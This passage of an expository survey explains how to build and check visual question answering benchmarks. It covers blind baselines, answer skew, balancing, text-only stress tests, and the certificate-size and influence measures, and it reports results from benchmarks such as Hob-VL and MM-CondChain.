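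A tester can still make a combination less likely to be familiar, for example by inventing attribute names. If a prompt explains that "dax" means red, the phrase "dax cube" is almost certainly new. But the model may replace "dax" with "red" and reason about an ordinary red cube. The test then shows that the model can use a new word, not that it can recombine colours and shapes. Using a completely new surface pattern avoids this substitution, but the pattern is itself an unseen atom, so a wrong answer could mean that the model cannot recognise it.

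A test can use rare pairings of familiar objects without introducing new words. Bahdanau and colleagues mention a violin under a car, which few photographs show. Questions about such scenes can reveal whether a model relies on what is usual, especially if the same test also has violins and cars in ordinary places. However, a rare pairing may still have appeared in the training data. The objects may also be harder to recognize in a rare scene, so a drop in accuracy could reflect trouble recognizing them as well as trouble combining concepts.

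Greater depth makes it easy to produce questions that are new as a whole. Ten given statements in a fixed order, joined by "and" or "or", with an optional "not" before each, already yield

2⁹ × 2¹⁰ × 4,862 ≈ 2.5 billion

formulas, where 4,862 is the number of ways to place the brackets. Many of these are logically equivalent, but no training set is likely to contain more than a tiny share of them, let alone with the same pictures. A model can't answer such questions by remembering them. However, every small piece of a deep formula, such as a "not" in front of an "or", may be thoroughly familiar. Depth is therefore a test of productivity, and cannot replace a test of systematic generalisation. It also makes questions longer and requires more facts from the picture, so a falling score does not by itself mean that the model has failed to combine them.

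## Questions that can be answered without the image

A high VQA score is evidence of reasoning about an image only if a model needs the image to reach that score. Testers check this with a blind baseline, the score a model gets from the question text alone.

Johnson and colleagues ran two blind baselines on CLEVR. One always gave the most frequent training answer for the type of question, and the other was a small network trained on the questions without the pictures. CLEVR has two sizes, eight colours, two materials and three shapes, so a random guess is right 50% of the time for size or material, 12.5% for colour and 33.3% for shape. Both baselines scored close to those figures, so the wording of these questions was almost no help in guessing the answers.

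### Measuring a blind score

A tester can usually run a modern VLM without the image. *HumanVQA* (2026) did this for most of its models and gave a plain grey picture to those that need an image. Accuracy on its 960 questions fell from 57–94% to 49–60%. GPT-6 Luna, for example, fell from 88.4% to 54.3%.

The prompt also affects how well models answer without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks without telling the models. Four leading models of late 2025 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and models often described pictures that did not exist. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. The reason is unclear, but a tester who only uses prompts that ask for a guess may underestimate how well models can answer from the text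 alone.

Figures like "70% to 80%" include lucky guesses. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for these with

blind retention = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c)

where a_blind and a_image are the accuracies without and with the image, and c is the accuracy of random guessing. On a yes/no test with c = 50%, a model that scores 60% blind and 70% with the image keeps 86% of its raw accuracy but only half of what it gained over guessing. The correction can change a comparison completely. One small model kept 83% of its raw accuracy on the benchmark BLINK and 85% on MathVerse, but the corrected figures were 27% and 66%.

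Luck is an even bigger problem when testers judge single questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra three times on 522 tasks with the pictures and videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 in all three runs, so it probably passed most of the 67 by lucky guesses.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. Some of those questions gave away their answers, since each model scored 45% to 50% without the images on MMMU-Pro, which had four options per question. But if three models guessed independently among four options, the method would also delete 1 − (3/4)³ = 58% of sound questions. On a yes/no test it would delete 7/8 of them, so it is unsuitable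 for most questions built from logic.

### General knowledge and regularities in the test

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of shortcut that make the image unnecessary. Knowledge-based shortcuts use what a language model has already learned about the world. The model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" fairly well because most refrigerators are about the same height.

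A model that takes a statistical shortcut uses regularities in the benchmark's questions and answers. In VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of rooms, the answer to over half of the counting questions is "2". CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, while bookcases were never the closer object in the 42 questions that mentioned them.

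A model could sometimes learn the same shortcut from the web or from other questions in the test. For example, the dishwashers in VSI-Bench are about 90 cm long on average, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model that knows their typical length could estimate it without looking.

General knowledge helps little when a program assigns shapes and colours at random, because nothing about the world makes a cube likely to be red. Statistical regularities are the main danger for a logic-generated test, and choosing the objects carefully does not remove them.

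### Paired images in VQA v2

Human-written questions have regularities because people ask about what they see. In the original VQA dataset, a system that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" reached 87% accuracy. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that answers had to be balanced for each question, because if they were balanced only across the whole dataset, the opening words would still predict the answer.

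They therefore built VQA v2, in which most questions come with two similar pictures and a different answer for each. Crowd workers looked at 24 pictures similar to the original and chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, had already done this for yes/no questions about clip-art scenes, where workers could simply edit the scene.

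A question-only network trained on the original data scored 48.2% on the original questions and 41.4% on the balanced ones. The best model with access to the images dropped from 60.4% to 54.2%, so it had also relied on the wording. The balance is incomplete because workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions. For example, it is hard to find a photograph in which the banana isn't yellow. A question-only network trained on VQA v2 still got 67% of the yes/no questions right.

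Pairs also allow a stricter score, which counts a pair only if the system answers correctly for both pictures. A system that ignores the image gives the same answer twice, so it can never get both right. One of the better models of the time, trained on the balanced data, got both right for only 17.7% of the pairs.

### The skew that logic creates

Quantifiers make some answers much more common than others, even when no human habits are involved. For example, scenes might contain ten objects, each of which is independently a cube, a sphere or a cylinder with equal probability and has one of six equally likely colours.

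"Every cube is red" is false as soon as one object is a cube of another colour. An object is such a cube with probability 1/3 × 5/6 = 5/18, so it leaves the sentence standing with probability 13/18. All ten objects have to do so:

P(every cube is red) = (13/18)¹⁰ ≈ 0.039

"Some cube is red" is false only if none of the ten objects is a red cube. An object is a red cube with probability 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18, so

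P(some cube is red) = 1 − (17/18)¹⁰ ≈ 0.435

A system that always answers "no" to "Is every cube red?" is right about 96% of the time without seeing the image. The same strategy is right only 56% of the time for "Is some cube red?"

Of the few scenes that make "Every cube is red" true, 45% contain no cubes. In logic, the sentence is true of such scenes because they have no cube that isn't red. A scene has no cubes with probability (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.017.

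The size of the skew, and even its direction, depends on the number of objects:

| Objects in the scene | "Every cube is red" is true | Share of those scenes without a cube | "Some cube is red" is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 79% | 16% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 25% |
| 10 | 4% | 45% | 44% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 20% | 68% |

In large scenes, the truth of both sentences becomes predictable. Fagin (1976), in *Probabilities on finite models*, proved a general result of this kind, now known as a zero-one law. Any first-order sentence built from predicates and identity is true in some share of the ways its predicates could apply to n objects. As n grows, that share approaches either 0 or 1 geometrically fast.

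Each first-order formula about shapes and colours can count objects only up to some fixed number, which is also why first-order logic can't express "most". Nearly all large random scenes have more objects of every kind, such as red cubes or blue spheres, than a given formula can count, so it has the same truth value in nearly all of them.

Sentences about position can be exceptions to the rule, because "left of" puts the objects in an order instead of holding between random pairs. "The leftmost object is a cube" is true with probability 1/3 however many objects there are. But adding objects to make "every" and "some" questions harder will, past a certain point, make them easier to guess.

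### What balancing repairs and what it leaves

Making "yes" and "no" equally common does not ensure that answering a question requires the image. Suppose a generator pairs "Every cube is red" with a random scene and puts "It is false that" in front whenever it needs the opposite answer. Half of the answers can then be "yes", but because the plain sentence is false 96% of the time, nearly all the "yes" questions begin with "It is false that" and few of the "no" questions do. A program that reads only these opening words scores 96%. Wang and colleagues use a similar method in Hob-VL but exclude formulas that are true much more often than false, or the reverse, and the main connective alone predicts only 52.5% of their answers.

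Balancing the answers separately for each type of formula works better, but a type can still be too broad. In the ten-object scenes, "Some object is a cube" is true 98% of the time and "Some cube is red" 44% of the time. If a generator balances all "some" questions as one group, the answers will still tend to be "yes" for short questions and "no" for long ones.

The safest method is to balance each question by choosing scenes so that it is true in half of them. A system given only the text then scores 50%. However, this changes the mix of scenes. For "Every cube is red", the "yes" scenes contain 0.8 cubes on average and the "no" scenes contain 3.4. A model that can count cubes but cannot detect colour could answer "yes" when there is at most one cube and "no" otherwise. It would be right 87% of the time on a balanced test, and no text-only baseline would reveal the problem.

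Excluding scenes without cubes helps only a little. The average number of cubes in the "yes" scenes rises to 1.4, and a colour-blind model can still score 83% by answering "yes" when a scene has one or two cubes.

The generator can remove this clue by making scenes in pairs. It can make a scene with three red cubes, where the answer is "yes", and then recolour one cube to change the answer to "no". Both scenes have the same number of cubes, so counting them doesn't reveal the answer. Such scenes are unusual, though, since only about one in 830 random ten-object scenes has exactly three cubes, all of them red.

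A balanced score also means something different from accuracy on random scenes. A model that answers 95% of the "no" cases and 60% of the "yes" cases correctly scores 94% on random scenes, where "yes" is rare, but 78% on a balanced test. The balanced score is more useful for judging whether the model understands "every", but it does not predict how often the model will be wrong about random scenes.

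Removing one clue to the answer can leave others in place. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies text-only problems about whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. The more rules a problem has, the more statements follow. In one of the paper's datasets, the answer was "true" for 93% of the problems with 80 rules.

They estimated how many extra problems a generator would have to produce, and mostly discard, to balance the answers. For problems with 15 facts, it would need at least 5.5 times as many. Balancing the average rule length as well raised this to 20 times, and also balancing the number of rules raised it to about 56 times. Finding every such clue in advance is impractical, so it makes sense to let a program search for them.

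### Training on questions from the same generator

A blind model that hasn't been trained on examples from the test will miss many of these regularities. It can't learn from ordinary text that the answer to "Is every cube red?" is "no" 96% of the time in one particular test, but a few dozen examples would be enough for it to learn this.

Brown and colleagues turned this into a stress test for benchmarks. They randomly split a benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a language model (Qwen2-7B) on the text and answers of four parts, and tested it on the fifth, without ever showing it an image. They repeated this until each part had been tested once, so every question was answered by a model that had not trained on it.

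The difference between its score and that of the same model without this training shows how much the benchmark's text teaches. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability that the model gives to the correct option, and for numerical questions it depends on how close the answer is. These were the results, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
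|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, are the ones whose questions are made from templates. A template repeats the same question with different objects, so a pattern learned from some of the questions carries over to the rest. Logic-generated tests share this weakness, and computing the reference answers from a scene record does not prevent it.

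Questions can be answerable without the image even when training on their text yields only a small gain. Training on MMMU's text barely improved Qwen2's score, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. MMMU covers college subjects, so GPT-4o probably relied on general knowledge. A benchmark needs both the ordinary blind baseline and the stress test because they detect different shortcuts.

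Some of the gain could come from splitting questions about the same scene across different parts of the data. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene together, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

Models can learn the same patterns without training on the test. Brown and colleagues made 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, using different rooms, and trained a video model on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them, so most of the apparent progress did not require the videos. In a more extreme case, Asadi and colleagues report training a small text-only model on the public training questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading models and the average radiologist.

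Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on logic problems from one sampling program and found that its skill did not transfer to a second program that followed the same rules of logic. BERT solved 95.5% of six-step problems from the first program but only 57.3% from the second. After they removed the link between the number of rules and the answer from the training data, its score on the second program's problems rose to 68.1%. They also proved that a network of BERT's design could solve all of these problems exactly, so the failure came from how BERT learned rather than from limited capacity.

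To reduce the shortcuts in VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues wrote filters that remove the most predictable questions, such as those about objects close to the average size for their kind, and released the result as VSI-Bench-Debiased. Without the videos, the score of the video model trained on the 10,000 extra questions fell from 44.7% on the original benchmark to 32.0% on the debiased one. With the videos, it fell from 57.1% to 48.7%, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, which shows that the gap grew because of which questions the filters removed.

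The filters removed 54% of the questions overall, but 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones, so the two versions test different mixes of skills. The gap hardly changed for models that already had low blind scores. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test on the smaller set, and they warn that removing questions can create new patterns.

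### Wrong captions that look wrong

Many benchmarks of compositional reasoning ask a model to choose between a correct and an incorrect caption for an image. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) examines 17 benchmarks of this kind, including a few that ask for the right image instead. People usually wrote the correct captions, while programs or language models produced the wrong ones, which often sound odd as a result. One benchmark pairs "The boy is playing in the park" with "The park is playing in the boy".

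The researchers tested whether such differences give the answer away. They had the language model LLaMA 2 compute how probable each caption was as a piece of English, and chose the more probable one. They also ran captioning networks without an image. They compared caption probabilities on 12 of the benchmarks, and published full text-only accuracies for three. Guessing gives 50% on each, and these were the average accuracies, in per cent:

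| Benchmark | CLIP, with the image | LLaMA 2, text only | Best captioning network, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCREPE | 72.9 | 70.9 | 82.4 |
| VALSE | 64.0 | 65.4 | 62.8 |
| VL-Checklist | 71.6 | 71.1 | 79.2 |

The LLaMA column shows the better result from two scoring methods, one of which favours short captions. Favouring short captions was enough to score more than 90% on the parts of SugarCREPE where the wrong caption is the right one with words added. The comparison uses an old, small version of CLIP, so current VLMs would presumably beat the text-only systems. But a score of 80% on SugarCREPE would still be weak evidence that a model had used the image.

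SugarCREPE had tried to prevent this by filtering its captions with language models. One of these models scored 53%, close to chance, when used as a blind baseline. Two models closely related to it scored about 68%, and another language model scored 80%. Filtering with one model removes the clues that model can find, but may leave others that a different model can use.

Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking correct and incorrect captions from the same source, and having models match several captions to several images at once. A logic-based generator can do both easily, since the same grammar can produce the true and the false sentences. The generator still has to choose these sentences evenly. For example, if it makes sentences false by adding a condition, longer sentences will again be false more often.

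### Baselines for a logic-generated test

*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) runs each multiple-choice question in four ways: with everything, without the question, without the image, and with only the answer options. Yes/no questions have no informative options, but a generator gives the tester access to the formula and the scene record, which makes further checks possible. For a test with balanced yes/no answers, a reasonable list would be:

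1. Find the most common answer for each formula pattern, such as "every … is …", and for each individual question that occurs often. Always giving that answer should score about 50%.
2. Train a simple classifier on surface features such as the first word, the main connective, the number of words and the number of negations. It takes seconds to run and shows which feature gives the answer away.
3. Run the VLM itself without the image, several times, both with the normal prompt and with an instruction to guess. A blank picture is a poor substitute for a missing one here. In a scene with no objects "Every cube is red" is true and "Some cube is red" is false, so a model might be reasoning correctly about an empty scene.
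4. Train a language model on many fresh questions and answers from the same generator, without images, and test it on new ones. If questions share scenes, keep each scene on one side of the split.
5. Train an image classifier on the pictures and answers without the questions. A score above 50% means that "yes" scenes look different from "no" scenes.
6. Compute the best possible score from an incomplete scene record, for instance with the colours deleted. This would expose the cube-counting rule, which none of the text-only baselines can detect.
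7. Where the scenes come in pairs, report how often a model gets both right. Random guessing achieves this 25% of the time, and giving the same answer to both scenes never does.

A small sample can hide the fact that questions are answerable without the image, or wrongly suggest that they are. On 1,000 yes/no questions, guessing scores between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. With 100 questions for a given formula pattern, the range is about 40% to 60%, so a score of 58% on that pattern without the image could still be due to guessing.

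## How much of a question a model must evaluate

A question can depend on the image but be answerable from very little of it. If a question joins ten statements about a scene with "and", and the first is false, the answer is "no" whether or not the other nine are true. A parity question, such as "Is an odd number of these ten statements true?", is far shorter but requires all ten facts, because changing any one of them reverses the answer.

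Length is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a question requires. Depth, the number of levels in a formula's tree, is also a poor measure, because ten statements joined by "and" can have a depth of nine or four depending on where the brackets go, with no change in meaning. Parity questions also become very long when a generator has only "and", "or" and "not" to work with. "Exactly one of P and Q" becomes (P ∧ ¬Q) ∨ (¬P ∧ Q), which mentions each statement twice. Building parity for ten statements this way takes at least 112 mentions, although anyone who recognised the pattern could just count the true statements.

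*JRDB-Reasoning* (Jahangard, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), a robotics benchmark paper, criticizes existing visual reasoning benchmarks for not clearly defining reasoning complexity. The mathematics of true/false functions offers two exact measures, influence and certificate size.

### Influence and certificate size

A yes/no question about n separate facts can be treated as a function F. Its input x is a list of n truth values, and its output is the answer. O'Donnell (2021) introduces influence through voting, as the probability that one person's vote affects the outcome. For facts, the influence of fact i is

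Inf_i(F) = the probability that F(x) ≠ F(x with fact i reversed)

where every combination of truth values is equally likely. Adding up the influences of all the facts gives the total influence, which is also the average number of facts whose reversal would change the answer.

Influence belongs to the question alone. Certificate size also depends on the picture. A certificate is a set of facts that settles the answer, whatever the remaining facts are. If a is the list of truth values in the picture, the certificate size is

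c_F(a) = the smallest size of a set T of facts such that F(x) = F(a) for every x that agrees with a on T

Buhrman and de Wolf (2002) use "or" as an example in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*. One true part is enough to show that a long "or" is true, but showing that it is false requires checking every part.

Three statements about the five-object scene are enough to compute both measures:

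- P: "A is red" (true)
- Q: "C is large" (false)
- R: "E is blue" (true)

In the question P ∧ (Q ∨ R), reversing P changes the answer whenever Q ∨ R is true. This holds for three of the four combinations of Q and R, so P has an influence of 3/4. Reversing Q changes the answer only when P is true and R is false, which is one of the four combinations of P and R, so Q has an influence of 1/4. R has the same influence because Q and R are interchangeable in the question. In the scene, the values of P and R are enough to establish that the answer is "yes" without Q, but neither value is enough alone, so the certificate size is 2.

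Other questions about the same statements give different values:

| Question | Answer | Certificate size | Influence of P, Q, R | Best score from one fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are all three true? | No | 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 87.5% |
| Is P true, and also Q or R? | Yes | 2 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 87.5% |
| Are at least two true? | Yes | 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 75% |
| Is an odd number true? | No | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 50% |

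The last column gives the best possible accuracy, over all eight combinations, for a model given only one of the facts. On the majority question, a model given only the truth value of P can use it as the answer and be right 75% of the time. On the parity question, a model given one fact, or even two, can do no better than chance.

Certificate size can also be measured for questions with quantifiers if each object's colour and shape count as separate facts. "Every cube has the same colour as some sphere" is true of the five objects, and settling this takes seven of the ten facts: A and B are red, C and E are blue, B and E are spheres, and D is not a cube. "Some sphere has the same colour as every cube" is false, and four facts are enough to show it, because A is a red cube and C is a blue cube, and no sphere can match both. The two sentences are equally deep, but the first needs almost twice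 as many facts as the second.

A small certificate can still be hard to find. If exactly one of ten statements joined by "and" is false, that statement alone determines the answer, but a model that checks the statements in random order will need 5.5 checks on average to reach it. Buhrman and de Wolf describe a separate measure, the number of facts the best strategy must look up in the worst case, which for "and" equals the number of statements. Certificate size is only a lower limit on how many facts a model must check to be certain.

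### Ten facts in seven kinds of formula

Wang and colleagues recorded influence and certificate size for every yes/no question in Hob-VL, their October 2026 benchmark. It has four questions about each of 1,000 generated scenes, and each scene contains ten labelled objects in three shapes and six colours. Another 2,000 questions are about 46 photographs the researchers took. Exactly half of the 6,000 answers are "yes".

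Each question combines ten facts in a formula from one of seven families:

| Family | Questions | When the formula is true | Certificate size | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 500 | An odd number of the ten parts are true | 10 | 10 |
| Parity of pairs | 1,000 | In an odd number of five pairs, both parts are true | 5–10 | 5 |
| Parity of majorities | 1,000 | Exactly one of two groups of five has a true majority | 6 | 3.75 |
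| Nested choices | 1,500 | Some parts decide which of the others count | 4–5 | 2.86 |
| Dense conditions | 1,000 | All of 24 "or" clauses hold, with five parts each | 4–8 | 2.55–3.30 |
| Chained conditions | 500 | All of eight "or" clauses hold, with three parts each | 3–6 | 1.77–2.48 |
| Misleading repetition | 500 | Exactly one of a set of clauses and a parity formula is true | 7–10 | 6.5 |

A "part" is one of the ten statements or its negation, and the program may also put a "not" in front of the whole formula. In the parity of majorities, three parts with the same truth value determine the majority in a group of five, so determining both majorities takes six parts. Changing one part changes its group's majority only when the other four are split two against two, which happens in 6 of 16 cases. Each part therefore has an influence of 0.375, and the ten parts have a total influence of 3.75.

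The last family can mislead models that rely on how often something appears. One part must be false for all the clauses to hold, but it appears three times without negation and twice with it, so its frequency suggests that it is true.

One question from the chained family has eight clauses and takes up 524 words in English, but three facts are enough to answer it. One clause requires that D is orange, G is a triangle or J is a circle. In the picture, D is yellow, G is a circle and J is a triangle, so this clause is false, which makes the whole formula false.

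The 6,000 questions form 3,000 pairs with the same picture and the same meaning. Wang and colleagues made the second question in each pair from the first with De Morgan's laws:

A ∧ B is equivalent to ¬(¬A ∨ ¬B)

A ∨ B is equivalent to ¬(¬A ∧ ¬B)

The program rewrote up to three places in a formula. For example, "A is red and D is green" becomes "It is not the case that A is not red or D is not green". The rewriting could lengthen a formula by at most 15%. A check of all 1,024 combinations confirmed that the two versions of every question have the same answer. They also have the same influences and certificate size, because these depend on the function and not on how it is written.

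Each question comes in two formats. The symbolic version lists the ten statements as p1 to p10 and then gives a formula. The English version is a nested list with lines such as "Both of the following conditions hold".

Hob-VL's second task has 1,000 questions about the photographs. Each question describes an object by two to five spatial conditions, and the model has to name the one object that fits. In one question, the object must be right of B or not above C, and it must also be left of D or above E. The answer is C, since C is not above itself and is left of D. Knowing whether two of the conditions hold for each candidate is enough to answer 870 of the questions, and the other 130 need three.

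### Scores with thinking off and on

Wang and colleagues tested eight models with "thinking" switched off or at a minimum, so that the models did not work through the problem at length before answering. They also tested one of the eight, GLM-4.6V-FlashX, with thinking on. These were the accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Yes/no, symbols | Yes/no, English | Identification, symbols | Identification, English |
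|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.1 | 48.7 | 35.7 | 40.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.4 | 50.2 | 32.2 | 43.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 21.6 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 48.5 | 27.1 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 49.6 | 49.7 | 16.5 | 24.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.0 | 48.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.6 | 50.4 | 23.0 | 28.6 |
| GLM-4.6V-FlashX, thinking off | 48.6 | 50.4 | 31.3 | 35.0 |
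| GLM-4.6V-FlashX, thinking on | 63.5 | 51.2 | 73.7 | 72.1 |

With thinking off or minimal, no model did better than chance on the yes/no questions. Several gave almost the same answer every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 said "yes" to 1.4% of the symbolic questions, and GLM said "yes" to 98.6% of the English ones. On the identification questions, guessing among the listed objects would score 16.9%, and always answering "B" would score 19.2%. Most models scored higher than both, and all eight did better on these questions in English than in symbols.

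Thinking raised GLM's score on the symbolic yes/no questions by 15 points and more than doubled its identification scores. Its score on the English yes/no questions barely moved. The gains depended strongly on certificate size:

| Certificate size | Questions | Symbols, off | Symbols, on | English, off | English, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1,772 | 45.7 | 82.6 | 52.9 | 62.2 |
| 5–6 | 2,856 | 49.0 | 57.4 | 49.0 | 47.4 |
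| 7–10 | 1,372 | 51.4 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 44.9 |

In symbols, the gain was 36.9 points for the smallest certificates, 8.3 for the middle group and 0.2 for the largest. Certificate size also varies with the type of formula, so these gains are weaker evidence than they appear that questions get harder as they require more facts. Most of the questions in the top row come from nested choices and chained conditions, where GLM scored 80.5% and 86.2% in symbols with thinking on. In the other five families it scored between 47.4% and 58.4%.

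The pattern is less consistent within a family. On the chained conditions, accuracy fell from 90.6% at size 3 to 69.4% at size 5, then rose to 95.5% at size 6, although only 22 questions were that size. On the dense conditions, accuracy changed little between sizes 4 and 6, apart from a small group at size 4.

For the parity of pairs, the certificate size is 5 plus the number of true pairs, because a pair with two true parts needs both of them in the certificate and any other pair needs only one false part. GLM scored 74% with no true pairs, 48% with one, 62% with two and 43% with three, so it did better when the number was even. A model that tended to conclude "even" regardless of the picture would produce this pattern. If that is what happened, certificate size had little effect on the scores.

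### Two answers to the same question

The De Morgan pairs allow two further scores. Both-correct accuracy is the share of all pairs in which a model answers both versions correctly. The conflict rate is the share of pairs with contradictory answers among those in which both answers are valid. Unlike GQA's consistency measure, the conflict rate does not require the model to get one of the questions right.

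A model that always gives the same answer never contradicts itself, and since half of the pairs have that answer, it gets both versions right half of the time. GLM's results need to be read against this, and against a coin tossed separately for each question (all figures in per cent):

| | Accuracy | Both correct | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Tossing a coin | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
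| GLM, symbols, thinking off | 48.6 | 39.1 | 18.9 |
| GLM, symbols, thinking on | 63.5 | 45.1 | 36.5 |
| GLM, English, thinking off | 50.4 | 49.5 | 1.7 |
| GLM, English, thinking on | 51.2 | 32.6 | 34.4 |

GLM contradicted itself far less often with thinking off, when it answered "yes" to 78% of the symbolic questions and 99% of the English ones. Those answers left little room for contradiction, so the higher conflict rate with thinking on does not mean that it reasoned worse. With thinking on, it gave conflicting answers to 36.5% of the pairs, although both versions of each question have the same meaning. That rate is high for a model that is right 63.5% of the time. If its mistakes on the two versions had been unrelated, the rate would have been about 46%, so its answers were only somewhat more consistent than that.

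Each score is informative only alongside the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers. Always giving the same answer guarantees 50% both-correct accuracy, and none of the eight models with thinking off or minimal reached that level. GLM in English came closest, and it nearly always gave the same answer.

### Other explanations for the low scores

Most of the eight models are small or built for speed, so the scores are weak evidence of what larger models can do with thinking on. On the yes/no questions, Wang and colleagues told every model except GPT-5.6 Luna to answer with exactly one word. With thinking off, such a model has to evaluate a formula with at least 54 nodes, and usually over 200, without writing down any intermediate results. Many people would also do badly under these conditions. The scores near 50% show that these models can't answer such questions without intermediate steps.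 GLM's improvement suggests that at least some of them could do better if they could reason before answering.

With thinking on, GLM could use at most 4,096 tokens for its thinking and answer combined. It hit this limit on 826 of its 14,000 prompts, and Wang and colleagues counted the unfinished answers as wrong. On identification, it failed to finish 144 of 1,000 symbolic questions and 100 of 1,000 English ones. It correctly answered 86% of the symbolic questions and 80% of the English questions it finished, so the limit substantially lowered its measured accuracy.

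The limit matters less for the English yes/no questions. GLM left 536 of them unfinished and got 56% of the others right. Even if it had answered all 536 correctly, its score would have been 60%, still below its score in symbols. The English prompts repeat every statement in full, so they are typically about five times as long as the symbolic ones, and that length may make the same logic harder to evaluate. Shorter English prompts could test this, for example by giving each statement in full once and then referring to it by number.

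The strict marking also affected some models with thinking off. DeepSeek Flash gave no valid answer to 317 of the 1,000 symbolic identification questions, often because it added an explanation, and Wang and colleagues did not search explanations for the answer. Its score of 16.5% therefore partly reflects failures to follow the required format.

A bigger gap is that Wang and colleagues did not test the models separately on single statements, such as whether object D is orange, or on the formulas with the truth values supplied as text. One misread fact reverses the answer to a parity question, so misreading the picture could by itself bring a model close to 50%. The results show that the models fail at the whole task of reading the picture and evaluating the formula, but not which step fails.

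### Depth in chains of conditions

Researchers at Alibaba and Zhejiang University varied depth directly in *MM-CondChain*, a benchmark from March 2026. Each question is a chain of conditions about an image, which the model must check in order. If all of them hold, the model answers a final multiple-choice question. If one fails, it stops there and answers a question specific to that condition instead.

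Google's Gemini-3-Pro did most of the construction. For each layer, it listed facts about an object and wrote a condition as a short piece of code. A program ran the code on the listed facts to confirm that the condition was true, and Gemini then translated the condition into English. Gemini also wrote a slightly altered condition that the program confirmed to be false. Each chain has a true-path version, in which every condition holds, and a false-path version, in which one altered condition ends the chain early. There are 975 such pairs about photographs, charts and sequences of phone screenshots. The program checks the conditions against Gemini's list of facts, not the image, so an error in the list could remain if Gemini also missed it when checking the image a second time.

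The main score, Path F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on true and false paths:

Path F1 = 2 × true × false / (true + false)

Path F1 is low whenever accuracy on either the true or the false paths is low. On the photographs, GPT-4o got 83.9% of the true paths and 12.8% of the false ones right, for a Path F1 of 22.2%. It mostly proceeded as if every condition held. Gemini-3-Pro had the best average over the three kinds of image, 53.3%, followed by GPT-5 with 50.3%. Gemini-3-Pro may have benefited because it supplied the facts. These models are no longer the best available.

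For three models, the researchers compared chains with a maximum depth of two, four and six layers, using photographs only. These were the Path F1 scores, in per cent:

| Model | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Relative fall from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.7 | 53.9 | 47.2 | 33 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 61.5 | 52.6 | 43.6 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 31.4 | 27.7 | 22.2 | 29 |

An extra layer here usually adds work, unlike extra brackets in a long "and". In a chain of six layers, the true path requires the model to accept six conditions. The false path ends at one of the first five layers, chosen at random, so the model evaluates three conditions on average. With two layers, the true path requires two conditions and the false path requires one. As depth increases, so do the number of conditions, the length of the prompt, and the number of questions at which the model could stop. A flat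 list of six conditions would be a useful comparison because it would require the same facts without the nesting.

The researchers take the fall as a sign that errors compound from layer to layer, but a rough calculation suggests this is only part of the explanation. At depth six, Gemini-3-Flash got 54.8% of the true paths and 41.5% of the false ones right. If every chain had six layers and the model judged each condition independently, it would have to accept true conditions about 90% of the time and reject false ones about 50% of the time to get these scores. The same rates would give a Path F1 of about 62% at depth two, but the model scored 71%. Single conditions therefore seem to be harder for the model in longer chains. This may be because the prompt is longer, or because the generator can't reuse an object or a fact, so later layers may have to rely on less obvious details.

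Making the conditions more complex had a similar effect. At the same depth, path F1 was 28% to 36% lower, in relative terms, for conditions with at least four logical operators than for conditions with at most two. The more complex conditions also had to mention at least four attributes instead of two, so this comparison, too, changes the number of facts along with the logic.

The false paths show that a question can be hard even when very few facts settle it. If the first condition is a long "and" with one altered detail, that detail alone proves that the chain ends there. GPT-4o still missed most false paths, perhaps because it failed to detect the detail or because it is biased toward treating conditions as true.

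## Separating errors of sight from errors of composition

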